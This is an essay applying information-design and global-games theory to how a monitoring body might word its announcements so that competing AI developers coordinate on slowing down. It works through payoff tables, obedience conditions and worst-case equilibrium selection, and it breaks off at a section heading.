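# Designing announcements so that slowing AI development is the only equilibrium

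## When a call to slow AI development can succeed or fail

A coordinated slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement under which the companies or states building the most capable systems all slow their work at about the same time. Proposals for one often rely heavily on information, in that someone tests the systems, finds a danger and tells the developers, who then hold back. Information design, a branch of economics, takes a group of decision-makers and their interests as given and studies how far a body with something to reveal can steer them by choosing who learns what. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in their survey *Information Design*, call that body the information designer and stress that it cannot force anyone to act. For AI, "monitor" is a more natural name, and a national testing institute or an international agency might fill the role.

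The developers' own remarks suggest why news of a danger may not be enough. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) interprets the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, it says that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face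 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likewise says that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

When players will slow only if others do, a warning that everyone believes can still lead to more racing instead of a joint slowdown. Some rules for releasing information remove the racing outcome, while others only make the slowdown possible.

### Two developers and three states

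The difficulty appears even in a small game. Two developers of the same technology each choose to slow or race without seeing the other's choice. The danger of continued racing depends on a fact that neither knows for certain, which economists call the state. The danger is high with probability 0.1, middle with probability 0.6 and low with probability 0.3. The table gives a developer's gain from slowing, which is its payoff if it slows minus its payoff if it races.

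| State | Probability | Gain from slowing if the rival races | Gain from slowing if the rival slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 0.1 | +2 | +5 |
| Middle danger | 0.6 | −3 | +2 |
| Low danger | 0.3 | −7 | −4 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured what a real developer would lose or gain by slowing, and only the signs and relative sizes matter. The rows for high and low danger use payoffs from the running example in Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, in which an investor pays 7 to invest, gets back 3 if a partner invests too, and gets another 9 if conditions are good. The middle row is not from that paper.

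In every row, the gain from slowing is larger when the rival also slows. Economists call such choices strategic complements and a game with this property supermodular. The consequences of this property differ from row to row.

When both developers know the danger to be high, each gains from slowing whatever the other does (+2 or +5), so both slow. A state in which a player would slow even if all the others raced is called a dominance state. Morris and colleagues assume that at least one such state exists for all players, because their method for removing unwanted outcomes has to start from players who would slow alone. When both developers know the danger to be low, each loses by slowing whatever the other does (−7 or −4), so both race.

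In the middle state, slowing gains a developer 2 relative to racing if its rival slows, and loses it 3 if the rival races. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone, given what it knows. Here there are two in which each developer makes a definite choice, one where both slow and one where both race. If a developer puts the probability that its rival slows at *p*, its expected gain from slowing is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.6. A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to slow or race expects to lose half a point by slowing, so it races. Both racing is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium, which for two identical players is the one whose action each prefers when it thinks the other equally likely to choose either action.

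The table shows only what a developer gains by switching alone, so it does not settle which equilibrium the developers would prefer, though Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks point to slowing. People also disagree about whether the real AI race has a middle row. On one view, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and disputes, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

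The monitor wants slowing in the high and middle states, which together have probability 0.7. Without news, the developers can only average over the three rows. The average gain from slowing is then −3.7 if the rival races and +0.5 if it slows. Both racing and slowing are equilibria even then, but a developer would slow only if it were at least about 88 percent sure that its rival would too.

### Signal rules and the promise behind them

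A signal rule specifies who receives which message in each state. One such rule is to sound a public alarm if the danger is high or middle, and otherwise announce that it is low. Another is to send each developer a confidential letter, with wording that differs between developers. Economists call a signal rule an information structure.

Players who know the rule can infer from a message how likely each state is. By Bayesian updating, each state's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the chance that the message would go out in that state. The alarm just described rules out low danger. Dividing the old probabilities of high and middle danger, 0.1 and 0.6, by their sum of 0.7 gives new probabilities of one in seven and six in seven.

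Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* how much the design of an investigation can influence a rational decision-maker. In their example, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor can double that rate by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. She knows how the investigation was designed, but convicting is still her best choice. Her average estimate of the probability of guilt stays at 0.3, because it is one half in 60 percent of cases and zero in the rest. A monitor works under the same constraint. It can make developers more alarmed in some states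 than in others, but it cannot raise rational developers' average estimate of the danger.

The prosecutor's trick depends on a legal duty to report whatever the investigation finds. Information designers generalise this duty into advance commitment. In Bergemann and Morris's timeline, the designer commits to a rule, then the state comes about, then the messages go out, and then the players choose. The designer need not know the state, just as a doctor can choose how precisely a test will reveal a patient's illness without knowing what the illness is.

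Without commitment, an announcement can no longer guarantee a slowdown. In the running example, suppose the monitor promises to announce "high" only in the high state, which would guarantee a slowdown if developers believed it. If the monitor then finds that the danger is middling, it still wants developers to slow down, so it has every reason to announce "high" anyway. Developers who foresee this will take "high" to mean "high or middle", and a developer that reads it that way and expects its rival to race will race as well. Bergemann and Morris grant that the commitment assumption may be problematic in many settings but defend it as a useful benchmark. Commitment is a lot to assume of a body that reports on dangerous technology under political pressure.

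### Why a warning that everyone believes may change nothing

Suppose the monitor keeps its word, the rule is to publish the state, and the state turns out to be middle. Both developers believe the announcement completely, so they are no longer unsure about the danger. Each is still unsure what its rival will do, and in the middle state its own best choice depends on that. A developer that has watched the other race for years and expects it to continue will race. The other reasons the same way, so both race, as each expected.

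Part of the trouble may be how the news reached the two parties, and it might help if each knew that the other had heard it too. A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when every member knows it. It has common knowledge when every member also knows that every member knows it, knows that every member knows that, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows until one of them mentions it aloud. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines and a signatory of "Pacing the Frontier", seems to have had a similar idea in mind. According to The Decoder, he sees the statement's main value in building shared awareness of the need to coordinate.

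A public announcement of the middle state makes the danger common knowledge, but it does not create common knowledge that everyone will slow. Slowing and racing are both still equilibria, and racing is still risk-dominant. The announcement removes one obstacle to slowing, the suspicion that the rival has not heard about the danger, but a developer can still doubt that the rival will act.

Higher-order beliefs are beliefs about what others believe, about what they believe others believe, and so on. They can change what a player does even when its view of the danger stays the same. Suppose developer B knows that the danger is middling, but thinks it 70 percent likely that its rival A has seen evidence alarming enough to make A slow whatever B does. For that, A would have to assign a probability above 0.6 to high danger and the rest to middling danger. B then expects A to slow with a probability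 of at least 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 B needs in order to slow, so B slows. *On Information Design in Games*, by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, bases its account of the subject on how information affects both beliefs about the state (here, the level of danger) and higher-order beliefs. Private signals that exploit both effects can set off a chain of such reasoning.

B's case also shows that a monitor can have reason to withhold some information from the developers, contrary to the instinct that a warning works better the more fully everyone understands it. If A had known for certain that the danger was middling, and B had known that A knew, B would have had no basis for its confidence. Bergemann and Morris list selective obfuscation first among the general lessons of their survey.

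### Permissive and unique implementation

A signal rule permissively implements an outcome if that outcome is an equilibrium of the game the rule creates, even if other equilibria exist. It uniquely implements the outcome if no other equilibrium exists. The literature calls these partial and full implementation. Morris and colleagues mostly use a notion in between. A supermodular game always has a smallest equilibrium, the one with the least of the action the designer favours, and they ask whether that equilibrium already produces the outcome the designer wants. If it does, every other equilibrium has at least as much slowing, so the monitor need not care which one the players reach.

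Suppose a public alarm sounds in the high and middle states. Once it sounds, there is a one-in-seven chance that the state is high and a six-in-seven chance that it is middle, so a developer's average gain from slowing is about +2.4 if its rival slows and about −2.3 if the rival races. Slowing after every alarm is therefore an equilibrium, and the rule permissively implements the monitor's preferred outcome, a slowdown with probability 0.7. But racing after every alarm is also an equilibrium, and in it the developers race even when the danger is high, though they would certainly have slowed had they known. If the alarm instead sounds only in the high state, slowing is the only equilibrium after it. The wide alarm does much better when the two rules are compared by their best equilibria, but the slowdown probability it guarantees is 0, compared with 0.1 for the narrow alarm.

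Under adversarial equilibrium selection, also called worst-case selection, a designer judges each rule by its worst equilibrium and picks the rule whose worst equilibrium is least bad. With a single decision-maker, as Bergemann and Morris point out, choosing among equilibria comes down to breaking ties, which is why the prosecutor did not have to worry about it. With several players the choice is crucial, and the standard shortcut of sending each player only a recommended action stops working. If each developer is told only to slow down, each can still suppose that the others will ignore their recommendations.

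Insisting on the guarantee worsens the result the designer can achieve, by an amount that varies a good deal. In the example of Morris and colleagues, there are two investors, one slightly more reluctant than the other, and good and bad conditions are equally likely. A designer who can count on the favourable equilibrium gets 1.9 of them to invest on average, while one who must allow for the worst gets at most about 1.5. The gap is larger in an example from Bergemann and Morris. Two investors face a project that is good with a small probability *ε*; otherwise, investing pays some amount *x*, between 0 and 1, if both invest and loses 1 if only one does. One of the investors knows whether the project is good. A designer who wants at least one of them to invest, and who can pick the equilibrium, need not tell them anything, because there is an equilibrium in which both always invest. A designer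 who expects the worst equilibrium can achieve this with a probability of at most *ε*/(1 − *x*). With *ε* at 1 percent and *x* at one half, that probability is 2 percent, compared with 100 percent for the designer who can pick the equilibrium.

Researchers have given two reasons for judging a policy by its worst equilibrium. Inostroza and Pavan (2025) argue in *Adversarial coordination and public information design* that policymakers who worry about bank runs typically do not trust the market to play favourably, so they evaluate a disclosure policy by the least favourable behaviour consistent with it. Morris and colleagues mention the second, which they take from the economist Russell Cooper. Players may treat their past actions as the default and change only when no other choice makes sense. If the default is the unwanted action, the worst equilibrium is the expected one. AI developers are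 already racing, so this argument seems to fit them, although neither Cooper nor Morris and colleagues had them in mind.

The argument against planning only for the worst equilibrium is that it need not be likely, so a monitor that does so may miss slowdowns it could have achieved. Ebert, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection*, adopt a standard between trust and pessimism, under which the designer may count on an equilibrium only if the players believe it to be risk-dominant. After the wide alarm, a developer that gives its rival even odds of slowing expects to gain about 0.07 by slowing itself. The wide alarm therefore narrowly meets this standard and delivers the full 0.7, compared with 0 under worst-case selection.

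### Where the theorems come from

Most of the results in this field concern finance rather than AI. Morris and colleagues list currency attacks, bank runs, political revolutions and contracts among interdependent parties as the settings in which economists have used games of this type. Inostroza and Pavan study investors who decide whether to pledge funds to a bank after a regulator's stress test, and say that the analysis extends to currency crises and the adoption of new technology. An AI slowdown resembles these settings, since a depositor who would leave money in the bank if others did is in much the same position as a developer who would slow if others did. But applying a theorem about depositors to developers is an inference by analogy, and no published result supports it.

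Several recent economic models of AI races reproduce the pattern of the three-state table. The closest is in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop, anywhere from a pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is high, only pacing is, which for two firms level with each other and with safety means advancing no faster than safety does. In between, both are equilibria. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a simpler calculation with the same pattern. Its developers either always work safely or never do, and unsafe work carries some probability of wiping out everything a developer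 has earned. When that probability is below about 0.515, the only equilibrium is for all developers to be unsafe. When it is above about 0.921, the only equilibrium is for all to be safe, and between those figures both are equilibria.

*Racing to Ruin* also finds two equilibria, but for a different reason. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When this suspicion is moderate, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause.

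None of these four models has a monitor that designs signals. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, the firms already know how the risk grows with capability, so a monitor would have nothing to disclose about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh do find that pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment, because it can build a larger lead before the other responds. This result concerns what firms observe about each other, not what a third party should tell them about the danger.

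*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a policy close to a signal rule. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers receive notice and pause related work. The notice is a public alarm, and it is unclear whether the recipients would still pause if each expected the others to carry on. Worst-case information design is meant to answer this kind of question, but three searches of preprints and one of the wider web, the latest in October 2026, found no paper that applies it to slowing AI development.

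The theory offers competing answers to what a monitor should do. The monitor could publish all the evidence and trust developers to coordinate on slowing. It could issue a single public verdict, designed so that developers slow even if each expects the least favourable response from the rest. It could send each developer a private, graded signal that gives it reason to expect the others to slow. It could make public statements only when a slowdown has begun to falter. Or it could report which developers have already stopped, instead of reporting on the danger.

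## Publishing the evidence and trusting developers to coordinate

The simplest rule a monitor could adopt is to publish whatever it finds. If every developer prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race once the danger is serious, they keep racing because they doubt each other. A clear public statement shows them all the same danger at the same time and lets them try to coordinate on the slowdown they all prefer. The monitor also never has to withhold or distort the truth, which matters because its influence depends on being believed.

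Publication also eases the problem of commitment. If the monitor releases its test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, developers can check them instead of trusting its word. (Some results, such as a working method of attack, it could not safely release.)

Economic theory lends this view some support. Bergemann and Morris consider a regulator who wants to prevent a bank run and can also choose which equilibrium the depositors play. This regulator has nothing to design, since it can make the payoffs common knowledge and pick the good equilibrium. They also give a reason to make messages public when choices are strategic complements. In their example, conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, and a firm that invests earns *x* in good conditions and loses 1 in bad ones. Each of the two firms earns an extra *ε* if both invest. A government that wants as much investment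 as possible should tell both firms to invest whenever conditions are good, and with probability (*x* + *ε*)/(1 − *ε*) when they are bad. If *x* is 0.55, that probability is 0.55 with no extra payoff and about 0.72 with an extra payoff of 0.1. Because the message is public, a firm told to invest knows the other has been told the same, so it counts on the extra payoff and tolerates a higher risk of bad conditions. But firms told to invest still can't tell whether conditions are good or bad, so the example supports public messages more than full disclosure.

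A monitor also gains less by withholding evidence when its audience already knows a good deal. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, consider one depositor and a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays with the bank earns 0.9 if it is solvent and loses 1 if it is not. A regulator who controls all the depositor's information can reduce the chance of a run on an insolvent bank to 10 percent. If the depositor has a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, the lowest achievable chance is 43 percent, and a depositor who knows the bank is insolvent always runs. AI developers test their own systems and may already know much of what a monitor would tell them. If so, the monitor gives up little by publishing, though this is an inference from a one-player banking example.

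### Recommendations and obedience

Under permissive implementation, the monitor can leave out the evidence and send each developer only a recommended action, by the revelation principle. Suppose that under some signal rule a developer slows after either of two letters, one reporting a failed safety test and the other a near miss. The monitor could replace both letters with the single word "slow". The developer wanted to slow after each letter, so it still wants to slow when it knows only that it would have received one of them. If the monitor relabels its messages to the other developers in the same way, their behaviour does not change either. Any outcome that some signal rule can produce in some equilibrium can therefore also arise in an equilibrium where the monitor sends only recommendations. The argument assumes that the designer picks the equilibrium, that every signal rule is feasible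 and free, that there is only one designer, and that the players choose once.

The one remaining test is obedience, which means that each player wants to follow its recommendation, given that the others follow theirs. Take one player and its rival. Let ψ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let σ(*a*, *b* | θ) be the probability that the rule recommends *a* to the player and *b* to the rival in that state. Let *u* be the player's payoff. The rule is obedient if, for each player, each recommendation *a* and each alternative *a′*,

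Σ ψ(θ) σ(*a*, *b* | θ) [*u*(*a*, *b*, θ) − *u*(*a′*, *b*, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states θ and all recommendations *b* to the rival. The bracket is what the player gains by following the advice instead of choosing *a′*, and the weights are the probabilities of each combination of state and advice. Dividing by the total probability of hearing *a* would turn the weights into the player's beliefs on hearing it, but would not change the sign. With more players, *b* stands for the whole list of recommendations to the others.

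*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) calls a rule that passes this test a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The concept extends Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator coordinates players by giving them recommendations, to cases where the recommendations depend on a state the players do not know. An outcome is permissively implementable exactly when it passes the test. The inequality is linear in the probabilities σ, so a designer can find the best rule by linear programming. If players hold evidence of their own, the inequality must hold for every piece of evidence a player might have, so better-informed players leave the designer fewer outcomes to choose from.

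### How little the test demands

In the running example, the wide alarm in effect recommends "slow" to both developers when the danger is high or middle, and "race" when it is low. Suppose a developer expects its rival to obey. When the recommendation is "slow", slowing rather than racing adds 5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.7 to its expected payoff, so it obeys. When the recommendation is "race", slowing instead would change its expected payoff by −7 × 0.3 = −2.1, so it obeys again. The rule therefore meets both obedience conditions, and the developers can both slow with the full probability of 0.7.

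Publishing the exact state also permits 0.7 but guarantees only 0.1, since racing remains an equilibrium in the middle state.

Suppose the monitor recommends "slow" in every state, including the one in which each developer is better off racing whatever its rival does. The sum is 5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as the average gain without any news, because advice that never varies carries no information. The sum is positive, so the recommendation is obedient. If we remove the high state, the other two terms add up to exactly zero, and the recommendation is still obedient. But no developer would then ever want to slow alone, so racing throughout would be an equilibrium under every signal rule. A recommendation can therefore be obedient even when no signal rule can guarantee that developers slow.

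The table compares the three rules by the probability that both developers slow. The middle column uses the risk-dominance standard of Ebert and colleagues.

| What the monitor announces | If slowing happens wherever it is an equilibrium | If slowing happens only where it is risk-dominant | In the worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Slow" in the high and middle states, otherwise "race" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
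| "Slow" in every state | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Full publication scores badly in the middle column because it lets developers distinguish the middle state, in which racing is risk-dominant, from the high one. By the standard of risk dominance, a monitor that publishes everything loses the slowdown in the middle state.

In the last column, full publication does better because merging "high" and "middle" into the single word "slow" removes the guarantee. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that this kind of loss is general. When the state is uncertain, a designer can always use only obedient recommendations without loss if and only if it judges each rule by its best equilibrium.

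His proof uses a game in which each of two players has a target action and one of two roles. A player in the first role loses 1 by missing its target, whatever the other does. A player in the second role wants to hit its target if the other player does and miss if the other misses. If the designer announces only the targets, neither player knows its role. Averaged over the two roles, each does best by matching the other, so both missing is an equilibrium, as is both hitting. If the designer also announces the roles, the player in the first role hits its target regardless, so the player in the second role does too, which removes the equilibrium in which both miss. Advice alone could not do this, so the example favours releasing the evidence over releasing only an instruction.

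### Advice that nobody follows

An investment example from Morris and colleagues shows how advice can fail even when each investor would follow it if the other did. Investing costs the first investor 7 and the second 8. Each gets back 3 if the other also invests, plus 9 if conditions are good, which happens half the time. If the designer can count on both to follow its advice, the scheme that gets an average of 1.9 investors to invest always tells the first to invest. It tells the second to invest whenever conditions are good and four times in five when they are bad. When told to invest, the second investor puts the chance of good conditions at five in nine. Since the first is sure to invest, the second expects to break even. The first expects to gain 0.2.

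The same scheme has another equilibrium in which neither ever invests. If the second never invests, the first loses 2.5 on average by investing. If the first never invests, the second loses 3 by following a recommendation to invest. This equilibrium therefore survives small doubts. The good equilibrium has much less room for doubt, since it requires the first investor to be about 93 percent sure that the second will follow its advice, and the second to be completely sure of the first. Morris and colleagues conclude that no outcome close to that of the good equilibrium can come from a rule's smallest equilibrium.

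Recommendations alone do work in some other games. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2026) studies very large populations in which an action becomes less attractive as more people take it, as a road does with traffic. Under a condition on payoffs that many such games meet (a strictly concave potential), all equilibria under a given signal rule have the same outcome, so plain advice can bring about essentially any obedient outcome without a rival equilibrium. A slowdown differs in both respects, because slowing becomes more attractive as others join and there are few developers. Koessler and colleagues observe that outside the kind of game they study, designers who want a unique outcome typically need complex signals, often with infinitely many possible messages.

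### Why players might choose the good equilibrium

Equilibrium theory does not settle which of two equilibria people will play. Thomas Schelling offered an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* discusses the book's influence on the study of such games. Schelling asked his students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. According to the American Economic Association, many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. It stands out, and each person expects the other to notice this, which is enough for them to meet.

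A public warning might work in the same way, by changing what each developer expects the other to do without changing the payoffs. In the middle state, it would have to make each developer more than 60 percent confident that its rival will slow.

Coordinating on slowing is harder than meeting a stranger. One meeting place is about as good as another, but in the middle state a developer loses 3 by slowing alone and forgoes only 2 by racing while its rival slows. The students also had no history with the stranger, while developers have watched each other race for years, so racing is already a strong candidate for the focal point. A published test result also describes a danger without singling out an action. The monitor could fix this last problem by publishing a plain recommendation to slow along with the evidence. This withholds nothing, so the guarantee stays at 0.1, and it gives the developers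 a common answer to converge on.

Defenders of disclosure can also object to the worst-case standard, which suits a regulator facing thousands of anonymous investors who cannot confer. The leading AI developers are few and can talk to one another, and Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks suggest that some would slow down if the others did. It seems too pessimistic to assume that developers with the same evidence and the same goal would settle on the outcome they all like least. Disclosure also suits developers who talk to one another, because once everyone has all the evidence, there is no private information to leak.

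This reply has merit, but talk is weaker evidence than it seems. Even a developer that intends to race has reason to promise a slowdown, since it presumably benefits if its rival slows. A rival that understands this learns little from the promise, unless it can detect a breach in time to respond. The same is true of public pledges, except to the extent that breaking one publicly would harm the developer.

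Publishing is also hard to reverse. Whitmeyer notes that once the state is common knowledge, players in a one-shot game can ignore any further message and play any equilibrium of the game they already know. So once a monitor has published that the danger is middling, nothing more it says about the danger can remove the racing equilibrium. To guarantee that developers slow down in the middle state, the monitor has to decide how to communicate before they know which state they are in.

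## One public verdict designed for the least favourable response

Neither publishing the exact state nor issuing a bare instruction guarantees a slowdown in the middle state. A monitor that wants a guarantee can instead look for the public announcement that works best if developers play the equilibrium that is worst for the monitor. Economists have worked out such announcements for bank runs and currency attacks, where the announcement is in effect a verdict on whether the bank or currency will survive. The equivalent for AI would be a verdict on whether a slowdown will succeed. The claims about developers below are inferences from the financial models.

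### A slowdown as a regime-change game

In a regime-change game, many players each decide whether to join an attack on a government, a currency or a bank, which falls if enough join. In Inostroza and Pavan's version, investors instead decide whether to support a bank by pledging funds. The bank avoids default if the share who pledge exceeds 1 − θ, where θ measures the bank's strength, which economists call its fundamentals. If θ is 0 or less, the bank defaults even if everyone pledges. If θ is above 1, it survives even if nobody does. In between, the outcome depends on how many investors pledge. The model has a continuum of investors, so no single one affects the total.

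A slowdown has the same structure if it takes hold once the share of players who slow exceeds 1 − θ. A higher θ means that fewer players are needed. At θ = 0.7, for instance, the slowdown takes hold if more than 30 percent of players slow. Greater danger might raise θ, perhaps because governments would back a small coalition sooner if the threat were plain. But θ also depends on how easily the remaining racers could do the work the others gave up, which a safety test does not measure.

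Suppose slowing is worth 1 − *c* more than racing if the slowdown takes hold, and *c* less if it fails. A player then slows when it thinks the chance of success is above *c*. The calculations below use *c* = 0.6, which is also how confident a developer must be that its rival will slow in the middle state of the running example. If everyone knows θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, the game has two equilibria, one where all players slow and one where all race.

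### Why private noise leaves a single threshold

The two equilibria depend on everyone knowing θ exactly and knowing that everyone else does. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) instead gives each player its own slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs, which economists call a global game. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey, works through the standard example, in which two investors decide whether to invest. In the equivalent game about slowing AI development, a developer that races gets 0, and one that slows gets θ if its rival slows and θ − 1 if its rival races. Each developer sees θ plus a random error, and every value of θ is equally likely beforehand.

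A developer whose reading is below 0 races, because it expects to lose by slowing even if its rival is certain to slow. A developer with a reading just above 0 knows that its rival's reading is about as likely to be below 0 as above it. The rival will therefore race with a probability of about one half, so this developer would expect to lose about half a point by slowing, and it races too. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.07, this raises the threshold below which everyone races from 0 to about 0.12. Each developer can work out that the other has reasoned this way, which raises the threshold to 0.20, then to 0.26 and 0.31, and after many more rounds to one half. Developers with readings above 1 slow whatever their rival does, and the same reasoning lowers that threshold from 1 to one half. The only strategy left is to slow if the reading is above one half and to race if it is below.

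A developer with a reading of exactly one half thinks its rival equally likely to slow or race, the belief that defines risk dominance. For games with two players and two actions, van Damme and Carlsson prove that as the errors shrink towards zero, this elimination forces players to choose the risk-dominant action. Morris and Shin point out that the errors can be arbitrarily small. The result depends on a player being unable to rule out that the other has a dominant reason to choose one action or the other.

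This is a problem in the middle state of the running example, where racing is risk-dominant. If the three rows were points on a continuous scale of danger and each developer had its own slightly inaccurate reading, then by the same reasoning developers would race there. Private noise makes the outcome predictable, but not necessarily the one the monitor wants.

The argument extends to crowds. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) consider speculators who can sell a pegged currency. A weak currency falls without an attack, and a strong one is not worth attacking. In between, the currency is "ripe for attack" and may or may not fall. They note that the European exchange rate mechanism was in this state for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s. If speculators know the fundamentals exactly, the theory does not determine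 when they will attack. If each instead observes the fundamentals with a small private error, there is a single threshold below which the peg always falls and above which it never does. Attacking is more profitable when more speculators attack, and the marginal speculator's gain falls steadily as the cut-off for attacking rises, so it is zero at only one cut-off.

For the slowdown, two equations determine the threshold. They mirror a pair that Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, use for citizens who may topple a government. Let players slow if their reading is above *x*\*, and let the slowdown take hold if θ is above θ\*. The errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, every value of θ is equally likely beforehand, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Then

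Φ((*x*\* − θ\*)/*s*) = θ\* and Φ((*x*\* − θ\*)/*s*) = *c*.

The first equation describes a slowdown that only just succeeds. Exactly 1 − θ\* of the players slow, so a share θ\* have readings below *x*\* and race. The second describes a player whose reading is exactly *x*\*. This player is indifferent between slowing and racing, so it must put the chance of success at *c*. The left-hand sides are the same, so θ\* equals *c*, whatever the size of the errors. With *c* at 0.6, the slowdown succeeds only if it needs 40 percent of players or fewer. For every θ between 0 and 0.6 it fails, although it would have succeeded had everyone joined.

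Lukyanov and Makhmudova also allow for a share of committed partisans, who act regardless of their evidence. In the slowdown version, a share *α* of players who always slow lowers the threshold to (1 − *α*)*c*. If a tenth of the players always slowed, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.54.

### Calling off the weakest cases in advance

A monitor can lower the threshold much further by committing to give up on some cases. In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, Goldstein and Huang (2016) study a policy maker who wants a regime to survive and promises to abandon it automatically if its fundamentals fall below a certain level. Players who see the regime still standing infer that it is stronger than they had thought, so fewer of them attack and the regime survives more often overall.

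The equivalent for AI would be a monitor that proposes a slowdown and promises to call it off if θ is below some cut-off, say 0.43. Suppose that players' readings of θ have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that players fear the slowdown will fail unless θ is above 0.5. Without the promise, a player whose reading is exactly 0.5 gives the slowdown an even chance of success. The player needs a probability of at least 0.6 to slow down, so it races. This justifies the fear, and players come to fear failure at higher values of θ, until the threshold reaches 0.6.

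Suppose the monitor has made its promise and the slowdown is still on. The marginal player can then rule out every θ below 0.43. Before the announcement, it put the chance of θ being that low at about 24 percent, and in all those cases the slowdown would have failed. The chance of success among the remaining cases is 0.5 divided by 0.76, or about 0.66, so the player slows. This chance must exceed 0.6 for every threshold that players might fear, not only for 0.5. Inostroza and Pavan state this condition in general form, and with these numbers the lowest cut-off that meets it is about 0.425. When θ is above that level, slowing is the only choice that survives elimination, so all players slow.

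After the announcement, each player has a new view of θ and also knows that the others have ruled out the same cases, so each expects the others to be readier to slow. Morris and Shin make a related point in their survey about markets that seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. The reaction can be rational because a public statement carries information about what other people now believe.

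The commitment therefore secures the slowdown for every θ between about 0.425 and 0.6. In this example it prevents no slowdown that would have succeeded without it. But it works only if players trust the monitor to call off a slowdown at, say, θ = 0.4, even though that slowdown would succeed if the monitor let the proposal stand. If they do not, the threshold goes back to 0.6.

Designing for the least favourable equilibrium also means calling off some slowdowns that could have succeeded. A monitor that trusted players to choose the favourable equilibrium could call off the slowdown only when θ is 0 or less, where it is bound to fail. A cautious monitor needs a higher cut-off, and how far below 0.6 it can set it depends on how accurately the players already observe θ. If the errors in their readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the cut-off can be about 0.31. At 0.05 it is about 0.50,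 and it returns to 0.6 as the errors vanish, because players with near-perfect readings learn almost nothing from hearing that θ is not very low.

### Acting alike without agreeing on why

Goldstein and Huang consider only rules with a single cut-off. Inostroza and Pavan allow any public signal rule and show that under the best one, by the worst-case standard, in each state either all players invest or none do.

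This is obvious if the monitor trusts the players, because it can recommend an action. It is less obvious under worst-case selection, because any extra information might support a worse equilibrium. The proof starts from an arbitrary rule, which may leave some players slowing and others racing. For each state and message, the monitor works out whether the slowdown would take hold under the worst response to that rule, then publishes this forecast along with the original message.

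If the forecast is success, each player rules out the states in which the slowdown would have failed, and the relative likelihood of the remaining states does not change. In every state ruled out, slowing would have been a loss under the worst response. It would also have been a loss at every earlier round of the elimination, because in a supermodular game the set of players who are sure to slow can only grow from one round to the next. Removing these states makes each player more willing to slow at every round, so at least as many players slow as would have without the forecast, and that number was already enough for success in the remaining states. Every player can follow this reasoning and conclude that the slowdown will succeed, so every player slows, whatever its own reading.

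If the forecast is that the slowdown will fail, everyone races. The slowdown succeeds in the same states as under the original rule, and no player is worse off. Some are better off, because nobody slows down when the slowdown fails or races when it succeeds.

The guarantee depends on the players still disagreeing about θ, even though they agree on what will happen. In the example with a cut-off of 0.425, a player with a reading above about 1.03 would slow even if everyone else raced. A player with a reading of 0.5 slows only because it expects others to, and it must not be able to tell whether those others are sure of success or are also relying on someone else. If the monitor published θ = 0.5, everyone would know that nobody had a reason to slow alone, and racing would again be an equilibrium. Inostroza and Pavan conclude that a good stress test of a bank should remove all doubt about how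 the market will react, without creating agreement about how sound the bank is.

### When a pass or a fail is enough

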